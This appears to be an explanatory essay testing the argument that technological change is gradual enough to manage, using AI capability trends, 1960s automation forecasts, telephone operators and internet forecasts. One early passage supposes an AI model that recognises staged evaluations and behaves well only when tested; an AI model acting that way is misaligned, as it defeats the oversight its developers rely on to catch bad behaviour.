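# How well arguments that technological change will be gradual enough to manage have held up

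## The gradualist argument and its four premises

The gradualist argument is that a technology will change things slowly enough for society to notice and correct problems. Economists, engineers, company heads and officials have made it about factory automation, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them expect lost jobs, accidents and misuse, but think workers will have time to retrain, firms to reorganise and governments to write rules.

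Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, presents a version of the argument that compares AI to electricity or computing. On this view, capabilities improve in step with data, algorithms and computing power, jobs reorganise around what people still do best, and institutions, "though often slow, eventually adapt". In support, Makrehchi lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that societies absorbed each of them into new norms and institutions. The timescales varied widely, however. Writing spread over centuries, while the printing press took decades to spread and to come under any kind of governance. Makrehchi also describes a rival view in which AI systems speed up their own improvement and spread faster than oversight can follow.

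Written out in steps, the gradualist argument runs as follows.

1. New capabilities take years or decades to spread into work and institutions (the slow-adoption premise).
2. Capabilities improve without large jumps ahead of their past trend (the continuity premise).
3. Lessons learned from today's systems still apply to the next, stronger ones (the transfer premise).
4. Institutions notice problems and act within the time they have (the response premise).
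5. Therefore society can manage the change.

Makrehchi states three of the premises openly and implicitly assumes transfer by expecting audits, incentives and legal remedies to keep working. The conclusion needs all four. Slow adoption and continuity provide time, transfer makes the experience gained in that time useful, and response means that somebody uses that experience.

One premise of the gradualist argument is that people adopt new technology slowly, and without it institutions may not have time to adapt. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of launch. An exam board that revises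 its rules every two years could easily have kept up with the electric motor, but pupils might use a chatbot for most of two years before the board has a rule about it.

Suppose adoption is slow but continuity fails. A developer tests each new model on a set of hacking tasks and plans to tighten security once a model passes half of them. One model passes 10% of the tasks, and the next passes 90%. The developer never sees an intermediate model that would have prompted it to tighten security.

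Lessons from earlier models can fail to transfer to later ones even when progress is steady. Suppose a developer has learned, over five models, to catch bad behaviour by staging situations in which a model could cheat unobserved, and the sixth model can tell a staged situation from a real one. The sixth model passes the tests, and the experience with the first five no longer helps. OpenAI relies on the premise that lessons transfer when it contrasts a discontinuous world with a continuous one, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

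The argument also needs the premise that people will respond, because even change that is slow, smooth and expected can go unmanaged. A mill town might have twenty years' notice that new looms will need only a tenth as many workers, but if its council spends none of those years on training, the weavers will still end up out of work.

In each case the conclusion loses its support but could still be true. An exam board that could change its rules in a week might still cope with the chatbot. The word "gradual" tends to obscure the difference between how fast a change happens and how fast people can respond to it.

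### Slow, smooth, and slow relative to the response

"Gradual" can mean that little changes in any one year, that change never jumps ahead of its past trend, or that the people responsible can notice, decide and act before the situation has changed much. A standard measure of AI progress shows how much these meanings differ.

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research group METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of each AI's success rate against that time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result measures how hard a task the AI can complete, not how long it can run unattended.

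A horizon of one hour that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold. After three years, the slower curve reaches about 35 hours, most of a working week, and the faster one reaches 512 hours, roughly three months of full-time work. Both curves are smooth, so the continuity premise holds for both, and showing that progress is continuous does not establish which curve it is following.

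Whether change is slow relative to the response also depends on how long the response takes. If an institution takes L months to go from the first sign of a problem to a working rule, and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. The table below sets L at 24 months. Its last three rows use measured doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which rounds 196 days up to the familiar "7 months".

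| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth during a two-year response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (worked example) | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months (worked example) | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

Turned round, the same formula gives a deadline. An institution that wants its rule in place before the horizon has grown fourfold has two doublings to work with: 14 months at the slower rate of the worked example, 8 months at the faster one, and about six months at the rate METR measured for models since 2024. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They point to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which needed two interim updates before the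 year was out. Even the vocabulary of the field treats slowness as relative: a "slow takeoff", in the definition of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, still has the world economy doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

The 89-day doubling time was 109 days in the previous version of METR's estimates. Between the two versions, METR changed its tasks, its testing software and its selection of models. METR attributes the shifts in individual horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to the software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since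 a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for the gradualist argument than a similar uncertainty in the rate would, because the deadline depends on the rate.

Smoothness fails when there is a discontinuity, a jump ahead of the past trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every 7 months and a new model takes it from one hour to eight overnight. That is three doublings, or 21 months of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 1.75 years. A change of rate is a lasting rise or fall in the speed of progress. It can happen without a jump, as when the doubling time shortens from 7 months to 4.

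The other measure that matters for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder ones. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI.

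Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that model m scores σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) on benchmark b, where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks and found that the best models had improved at a nearly constant rate of about 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale.

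They also worked out a conversion to time horizons, in which each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, so a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon growing 7.6-fold a year. The same progress looks linear on one graph and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis" and argues that no existing scale has steps of equal size. If an hour of horizon were a fixed amount of ability, Lewis observes, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined. Equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

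So a claim that AI is improving "slowly" or "explosively" depends heavily on the choice of axis. Discontinuities depend on it less because they are measured in years. If a model arrives two years ahead of the extrapolated curve, stretching the axis and the curve together leaves it two years ahead, though the result still depends on the choice of curve.

Changes in the rate of progress are harder to establish. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But their procedure also detected acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained models most intensively. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

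### How to score a forecast

Forecasts of slow change and forecasts of fast change have to meet the same conditions.

1. The forecast has a date, and an outsider could check it. "AI will transform work" fails on both counts.
2. It names a quantity, such as a share of firms, a number of jobs or a score on a test.
3. The error comes out in years (how early or late the thing happened) or in size (how far off the quantity was on the day).
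4. It concerns capability, adoption or consequences, and only evidence of that kind counts for or against it.

The argument depends most on the last condition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy or national security. Someone who predicts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level across most valuable work, by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A long time horizon is likewise evidence only about capability. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration.

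Some published tests fall short of these conditions. Makrehchi proposes five tests for telling continuity from rupture, including whether simple trends still predict performance, whether audits still reduce harm, and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt "within years" or buckle within months. These tests cover the right things, but none has a threshold, so two people could look at the same labour market and report opposite results.

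A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, comes much closer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A smooth curve from five hours in November 2025, when the previous record-holder came out, to 24 hours at the end of 2026 would reach 12 hours in early July. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the median forecast was about five months behind at that point.

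The error in size is far less certain, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks give no reliable measurements above 16 hours, which is barely past the bottom of Cotra's range. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If capabilities exceed what the tests can measure before a forecast's date arrives, the forecast should be scored as "unresolved", whether it predicted fast or slow progress.

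Which forecasts we score matters as much as how we score them. Famous wrong predictions are a biased sample, because people repeat predictions that failed badly and rarely reprint the dull ones that came true. Suppose 1,000 engineers forecast the spread of a machine, 900 of them come close, and a magazine later prints the ten worst forecasts. The magazine's readers would see only wrong forecasts, even though 90% of the engineers were close. In the same way, a list of experts who dismissed a technology makes slow forecasts look foolish, and a list of failed promises of flying cars does the same for fast ones. A fairer sample includes every forecast from a set chosen before the outcome was known, such as a survey or a tournament.

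A forecast of slow change can also be accurate on average but wrong for the people most exposed. Suppose an economist correctly predicts that a machine will remove 1% of a country's jobs over ten years. If all the losses fall on one occupation with 2% of the workforce, half the people in that occupation lose their jobs. Makrehchi counts the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, among the upheavals that evolving states and markets absorbed. This is a far worse case, because the "massive demographic shifts" in that entry include the deaths of most of the indigenous people of the Americas.

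## Automation forecasts and whether workers had time to adjust

The American dispute over automation in the 1960s is a useful test because both sides published figures before anyone knew the outcome. Unemployment averaged about 3% in 1953, at the end of the Korean War. It then rose slowly, and each economic recovery left more people out of work than the one before. Many Americans blamed computers and self-regulating machinery.

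### The dispute of the 1960s

In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation. The committee mainly argued that computers combined with automatic machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Most families got their income from jobs, so as machines took over the work, people would lose the money to buy what the machines made. Goods would go unsold, and more workers would lose their jobs. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking and that government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

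The committee rejected the idea that there was plenty of time to adjust. Farming had taken centuries to replace hunting and gathering, and industry had reached most of mankind in under 200 years, but the effects of the new machines were visible almost at once across the industrial world. As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5% so far that decade. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure, which left out the many who had stopped looking.

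Congress responded in August 1964 by creating a commission. The New York Review of Books described its purpose as "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment" and noted that only two of the fourteen members were economists. The others included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr of the computer maker IBM. Unemployment was already falling before the commission met. It was about 5.0% when the law passed and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

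*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, growth rose less, from 2% to 2.5%. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2% a year, and in about 24 years at 3%. The commission thought this acceleration was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing, but it concluded that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred" and did not expect one in the next decade.

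The commission also had evidence on how much warning society could expect. One of its studies traced 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years early in the century to 24 between the wars and 14 after 1945. A second study, of 12 innovations, found that half the firms in an industry then took another 1 to 15 years to adopt an innovation. The commission inferred that most discoveries likely to matter by the mid-1970s were already in commercial development, so people could anticipate them. This was a reasonable use of the slow-adoption premise, although the samples were small and the first study suggested that the warning time had more than halved.

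The commission based its case against the memorandum mainly on how fast output had to grow to keep unemployment from rising. That rate is the growth in output per hour plus the growth in the labour force, minus any decline in working hours. The commission expected output per hour in the whole economy to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by 0.3% to 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year, and the US economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. So the commission was optimistic only if the government used tax cuts, public spending and monetary policy to keep demand growing unusually fast.

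Recent history suggested that this could work. From 1953 to 1960, output grew by 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. After 1960, output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum, objected in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, that growth of as much as 6% had produced no new jobs for "the displaced, the young, the unskilled". The 1965 figures count against his claim about the unskilled. Unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9% that year, while among college graduates it fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire the workers they find most attractive first and reach the back only when demand is high.

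The two documents agreed more on remedies than on diagnosis. Both called for public works or public jobs and some kind of guaranteed income. The memorandum justified the income guarantee on the grounds that jobs were disappearing, whereas the commission thought that rising productivity had made one affordable. The commission proposed spending about $2 billion to create 500,000 public service jobs for people who could not find other work, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the tax office would pay money to families below a set income. It also recommended 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match people with jobs, and help for families who wanted to leave declining areas.

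The memorandum's forecasts held up poorly. It had warned that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers spread through the service industries as many experts anticipated. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, private payrolls outside farming grew from about 49 million in 1964 to about 64 million in 1974. Productivity growth, which the memorandum had expected to speed up, slowed after 1973 from nearly 3% a year to about half that. The claim that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially was also wrong, at least at first. The rate for non-white workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, though that was still twice the rate for white workers.

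People also did not leave the labour market on the scale the committee feared. Employment roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000, from 69 million to 137 million, and the share of people aged 16 and over with a job rose from 56% to 64% because more women were working. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from about 97% in the mid-1960s to about 89% in 2019, with the largest declines among men with little education. Economists disagree about how much of that decline technology caused, but men with little education were among the people the committee worried about.

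The commission's own projection of 88.7 million people in work in 1975 was close to the actual figure of 85.8 million, and the two differed partly because statisticians had stopped counting workers aged 14 and 15. But the projection assumed 3% unemployment, and in 1975, a recession year, the rate was 8.5%. Output had grown by only about 3% a year over the decade, well short of the required 4%. Productivity growth was slowing as unemployment rose, the opposite of what one would expect if machines were pushing people out of work. The commission was right about the technology, but its reassurance depended on a policy that did not last. Congress paid for several hundred thousand public service jobs in the late 1970s but ended the programme in the early 1980s, and it never enacted a general income floor.

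### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made a far bolder forecast about machines and a calmer one about jobs. Both appear in Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*. Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "any work a man can do", as quoted in *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on AGIRecord, a site that collects AI predictions. *This week in The History of AI* attributes the sentence to Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The forecast failed by either date. In 2026, at least 41 years after the deadline, no machine can do every kind of human work.

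Simon nevertheless expected people to stay in work. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon's reasoning started from comparative advantage, the idea that it is efficient to give each worker or machine the task at which its lead is greatest or its lag smallest. Suppose a machine can type 100 pages or deliver 10 parcels in an hour, while a person can type 10 pages or deliver 5 parcels. The machine is better at both, but as long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to have the machine type and hire the person for deliveries.

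This argument gives reason to expect that people will keep their jobs, but their wages could still collapse. A machine can deliver in half an hour the five parcels that a person delivers in an hour. If the machine costs $20 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $10 an hour for that work. If the machine's price falls to $2 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour delivering parcels.

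American wages did not collapse, and Simon's forecast about employment was largely right, but his income forecast in the same book was much less accurate. According to *Automation Anxiety* (2013), on the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse, Simon expected the average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars after the turn of the century. The economist Robert Heilbroner doubted this. If incomes kept growing by 3% a year, they would reach $224,000 a century later, and he thought people would stop wanting more goods long before then. Average family income in 2000 was about $66,000, or roughly $12,400 in 1966 dollars, which was less than half of Simon's figure. Incomes did not reach the level at which Heilbroner expected people to stop wanting more goods.

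### Whether the people displaced had time

The commission thought policy could control the general level of unemployment, but it expected the displacement of particular workers to continue. The number of farm owners and workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. Some people who left farming found new careers through education, but too many, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

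British handloom weavers had decades to adjust to the power loom. Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785, but early machines worked poorly, and Britain had only about 2,400 of them by 1813. It had about 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. By the estimates historians usually cite, the number of handloom cotton weavers kept growing and reached about 240,000 in the 1820s. Their weekly earnings fell from around 20 shillings in the early 1800s to about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Food became cheaper after 1815, so their living standards fell less than their earnings.

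Much of the fall in handloom weavers' wages came before power looms were common, because weaving plain cotton was easy to learn and too many people had entered the trade during its good years. The power loom then removed any prospect of recovery. By 1850 only about 43,000 handloom weavers were left. They had decades of warning, but few had the savings or skills to leave, and many brought their children into the trade because they needed the extra income. Parliament held an inquiry in 1834 and 1835. In its 1841 report, a royal commission rejected a minimum wage and advised weavers to find other work.

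The national figures also show a long delay. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared existing estimates of British output with an index of wages adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On these figures, a prediction in 1780 that machines would eventually make workers better off would have been correct, but most adults alive then died before it came true. Other historians have produced wage series that rise sooner, so the exact length of the delay is uncertain.

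Neither case isolates the effect of a machine on the people it replaced. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) comes much closer by studying American telephone operators. Until the late 1910s, operators at AT&T, the dominant phone company, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard by hand. In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were operators, and the share was about 4% among young, white, American-born women, whom AT&T mostly hired. Dial telephones and mechanical switches then replaced most of them, one city at a time.

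AT&T began installing dial equipment in the late 1910s, had 32% of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and finished only in 1978. But the change was abrupt for operators in any one city. After engineers had spent two or three years preparing an exchange, they switched it over in a few minutes. Slow national adoption therefore gave no extra time to operators whose cities switched early.

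Feigenbaum and Gross used company archives and local newspapers to date the switch in 261 cities with populations of up to 100,000, and compared them with about 2,600 similar-sized cities that had not switched by 1940. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, using family trees that genealogists had linked to census records, so they could follow women whose surnames changed at marriage. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, then compared that gap between cities that had switched and cities that had not.

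Operators whose city switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. Most young women left the job anyway, so this reduced the share who stayed by about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Among the women who still worked, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points, and they were typically in occupations that paid about 5% less than those they would otherwise have held. The pay result compares occupations because the census did not record individual wages until 1940.

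The next generation did better. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women with jobs. More of them worked in restaurants or as secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed secretaries and typists before. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, moved mainly into restaurant work and ended up in slightly lower-paying occupations.

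The evidence that young women's employment held up is imprecise. Operators were a small share of the age group, and the switch removed jobs equal to 0.66% of it. The estimated effect on employment was close to zero, but with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points, employment could have fallen by almost as much as the 0.66% removed. Wages could also have risen or fallen by 10% without the estimates clearly detecting it. The job losses were harder to offset in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, which supports the commission's view that adjustment depends on demand.

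A labour market can adjust to automation in time because new workers enter other trades, while the old workers bear most of the loss. A forecast in 1920 that young women would still find work after telephone operators' jobs had gone would have been correct, but little help to a 30-year-old operator who had expected to make a career of it. The US Women's Bureau followed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that 51 had work a year later. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

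### Two modern forecasts

Forecasters have also underestimated what machines could do. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules. They classed truck driving as non-routine work with little scope for automation. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane gave the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to take in so much information that they found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules.

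In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles in ordinary traffic with a person ready to take over. Its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it provided hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week across several American cities.

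The explanation for why driving was hard to automate was sensible in 2003. Engineers later got around the problem by training software on large numbers of examples instead of writing out all the rules for a left turn. The transfer premise failed because a lesson from one kind of computing did not carry over to the next. Neither work can be scored strictly as a forecast, however, because neither gave a date. The general public could ride in a driverless taxi 16 years after the book came out, which is sooner than "hard to imagine" suggests but still a long time for a driver planning a career. The economists were wrong about what machines could learn to do, but most driving jobs have so far survived for two decades, and the United States still had about 2 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2024.

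Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University took the opposite view of driving in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of the skills each job required. They then used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% made up 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two".

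Frey and Osborne forecast that it would become technically possible to automate 47% of jobs. They said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would automate, but many people read the figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. US employment grew from about 144 million in 2013 to more than 160 million in 2025, which would be strong evidence against a forecast of job losses but not against a forecast of what machines could do. Their forecast extends as late as 2033, so it is unresolved. It will be hard to settle even then, because they did not say what a machine would have to do for an occupation to count as automatable.

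Frey and Osborne's estimate also depends on treating each occupation as a single unit. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing, they put only 9% of US jobs at high risk. Some of Frey and Osborne's rankings have held up better than others. They gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation, which looks reasonable now. They gave writers and authors less than 4%, but within ten years millions of people were using chatbots to write for them.

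The table shows how each forecast did against the conditions set out earlier. The two works on driving share a row, and each conditional forecast is listed with the condition it depends on.

| Forecast | Date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | 1964 | Little private job creation in coming years if computers spread through services | About 15 million more private jobs by 1974 | Wrong |
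| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | 1964 | Productivity growth will speed up | It roughly halved after 1973 | Wrong |
| National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress | 1966 | No sharp break in technical progress within a decade | No break in productivity growth; a slowdown from 1973 | Right |
| National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress | 1966 | 88.7 million people in work in 1975, given 3% unemployment | 85.8 million, with 8.5% unemployment | Jobs about 3% too high; condition not met |
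| Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Not achieved by 2026 | Wrong by at least 41 years |
| Simon | 1965 | Automation compatible with high employment | Employment roughly doubled by 2000 | Largely right |
| Simon | 1965 | Average family income of $28,000 (1966 dollars) after 2000 | About $12,400 in 2000 | More than twice too high |
| Autor, Levy and Murnane; Levy and Murnane | 2003, 2004 | Driving is hard to automate (no date) | Public driverless taxis from 2020; most driving jobs remain | No strict score; underestimated capability |
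| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | 47% of US jobs technically automatable in perhaps 10 to 20 years | Range runs to 2033 | Unresolved |

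## Internet forecasts: uneven adoption and late regulation

Forecasts about the internet in the 1990s were wrong in both directions. Well-known commentators said it would fade or collapse, while telecoms companies said its traffic was doubling every 100 days. Two researchers who measured the traffic found it was doubling about once a year. The US government chose to put off making most rules until problems appeared.

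### Forecasts of failure

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek on 27 February 1995. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online (The 1995 Blog, 2015). Two of his reasons were that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople (Elon University collection of early predictions). The first was a fair description of early 1995, but web browsers were soon encrypting card numbers, and shoppers turned out not to need salespeople. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995.

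Stoll was wrong to doubt that people would shop online, but less wrong to doubt that they would do so "soon". Five years after his essay, online sales were 0.8% of US retail, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (FRED, 2026). He gave no date, so his error can't be measured in years.

In December 1995, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in the trade magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" because too many people were trying to use it. The internet had serious outages in 1996, including one that cut off America Online's six million customers for 19 hours, but it did not collapse as a whole. *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997) describes how he kept a promise to eat his words by eating the column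 with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a conference.

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in June 1998 that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other. He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had (reprinted in Econlib 2014). Krugman has since admitted that he was wrong about the internet petering out, in a column arguing that AI's economic effects will also be slow to arrive.

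Krugman's claim about the economy is harder to judge, and BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* defends it. Output per hour in US business grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2005, about twice the rate of the previous two decades, and economists credit information technology with much of the increase. That counts against his claim as of 2005, the deadline he set. But growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year, and nobody has a good estimate of how much the fax machine contributed.

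All three forecasts are famous because they failed, so they are poor evidence of what most experts expected at the time.

### How fast traffic was growing

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or every three months, appeared in company presentations, the business press and official speeches. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T's research labs checked it against the data they could find. They found that traffic on the public internet was growing by about 100% a year, much faster than on any other network but far more slowly than the industry claimed.

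Something that doubles every 100 days grows 12.6-fold in one year and about 2,000-fold in three, while something that doubles every year grows only 8-fold in three. If a company built cables for the faster rate and demand grew at the slower one, after three years it would have had about 250 times as much capacity as it needed.

A slide from *what happened instead of measurement*, by the internet measurement group CAIDA, shows how implausible the faster rate was. Doubling every 90 days for six years would have multiplied traffic by 16 million. To produce that much, some 500 million people would each have had to receive 1.5 megabits a second around the clock, when most users had slow modems and were online for about an hour a day.

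Few people could check the claim that Internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, because the publicly funded network that had published traffic statistics closed in 1995 and the commercial networks kept theirs private. Even people with good data repeated it. In March 2000 the head of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to one another, said that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so, but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling had taken more than 200 days.

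The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had once been true. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* estimates that US backbone traffic roughly doubled each year from 1990 to 1994, then grew about 90-fold in the two years to December 1996. That is six and a half doublings, which put traffic about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. From 1997 it went back to doubling about once a year. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because the best source of data disappeared in the middle of it, but the premise that change is continuous clearly failed for those two years. The industry mistakenly treated the growth rate of two exceptional years as permanent. Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a 2010 message to a mailing list of network engineers, associates the 100-day figure with WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet.

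Coffman and Odlyzko also forecast that data traffic in the United States would overtake voice traffic around 2002 if growth continued at the same rate. It did so in 2001 or 2002. The faster forecast was wrong and expensive. In a later chapter, *Growth of the Internet*, they explain that belief in even faster growth had encouraged investment in telecoms, and that the crash of 2000 came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded demand.

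In *The myth of Internet time*, published as the dot-com bubble burst, Odlyzko rejected the popular idea that the internet had made everything in business move several times faster. He argued that new products still took about a decade to be widely adopted, because millions of people each had to decide to change what they did. He also warned against the opposite error of dismissing the internet as the CB radio of the 1990s.

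Internet use fits this fairly well. About 14% of American adults were online in 1995, half in 2000 and just over two-thirds in 2005. That was still quick by historical standards. According to figures Pew Research Center (2014) took from The Economist, the Web reached a quarter of Americans in 7 years, compared with 35 for the telephone and 46 for electricity. The comparison somewhat favors the Web, because it ran on phone lines and computers people already had.

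### Why newspapers fell faster than shops changed

People who were online still did some things offline. The table compares the online share of US retail sales in the last quarter of each year, from FRED, with newspapers' advertising revenue, from Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023).

| Year | Online share of retail sales | Newspaper advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.6% | $46.3 billion |
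| 2005 | 2.6% | $49.4 billion |
| 2009 | 4.1% | $27.6 billion |
| 2015 | 7.4% | $20.4 billion |
| 2020 | 15.0% | $9.6 billion |
| 2022 | 14.6% | $9.8 billion |

Retail changed even more slowly than Odlyzko's decade would suggest. The online share of sales passed 5% in 2011 and reached 10% in 2019. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put it at 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports nearly 18% for the third. Much of the increase between those quarters probably comes from a September data revision, since the sales growth PYMNTS reports would raise the share by less than one percentage point in a whole year. The series also excludes online travel services, ticket agencies and stockbrokers, as the Census Bureau notes, and these were among the first businesses to move online.

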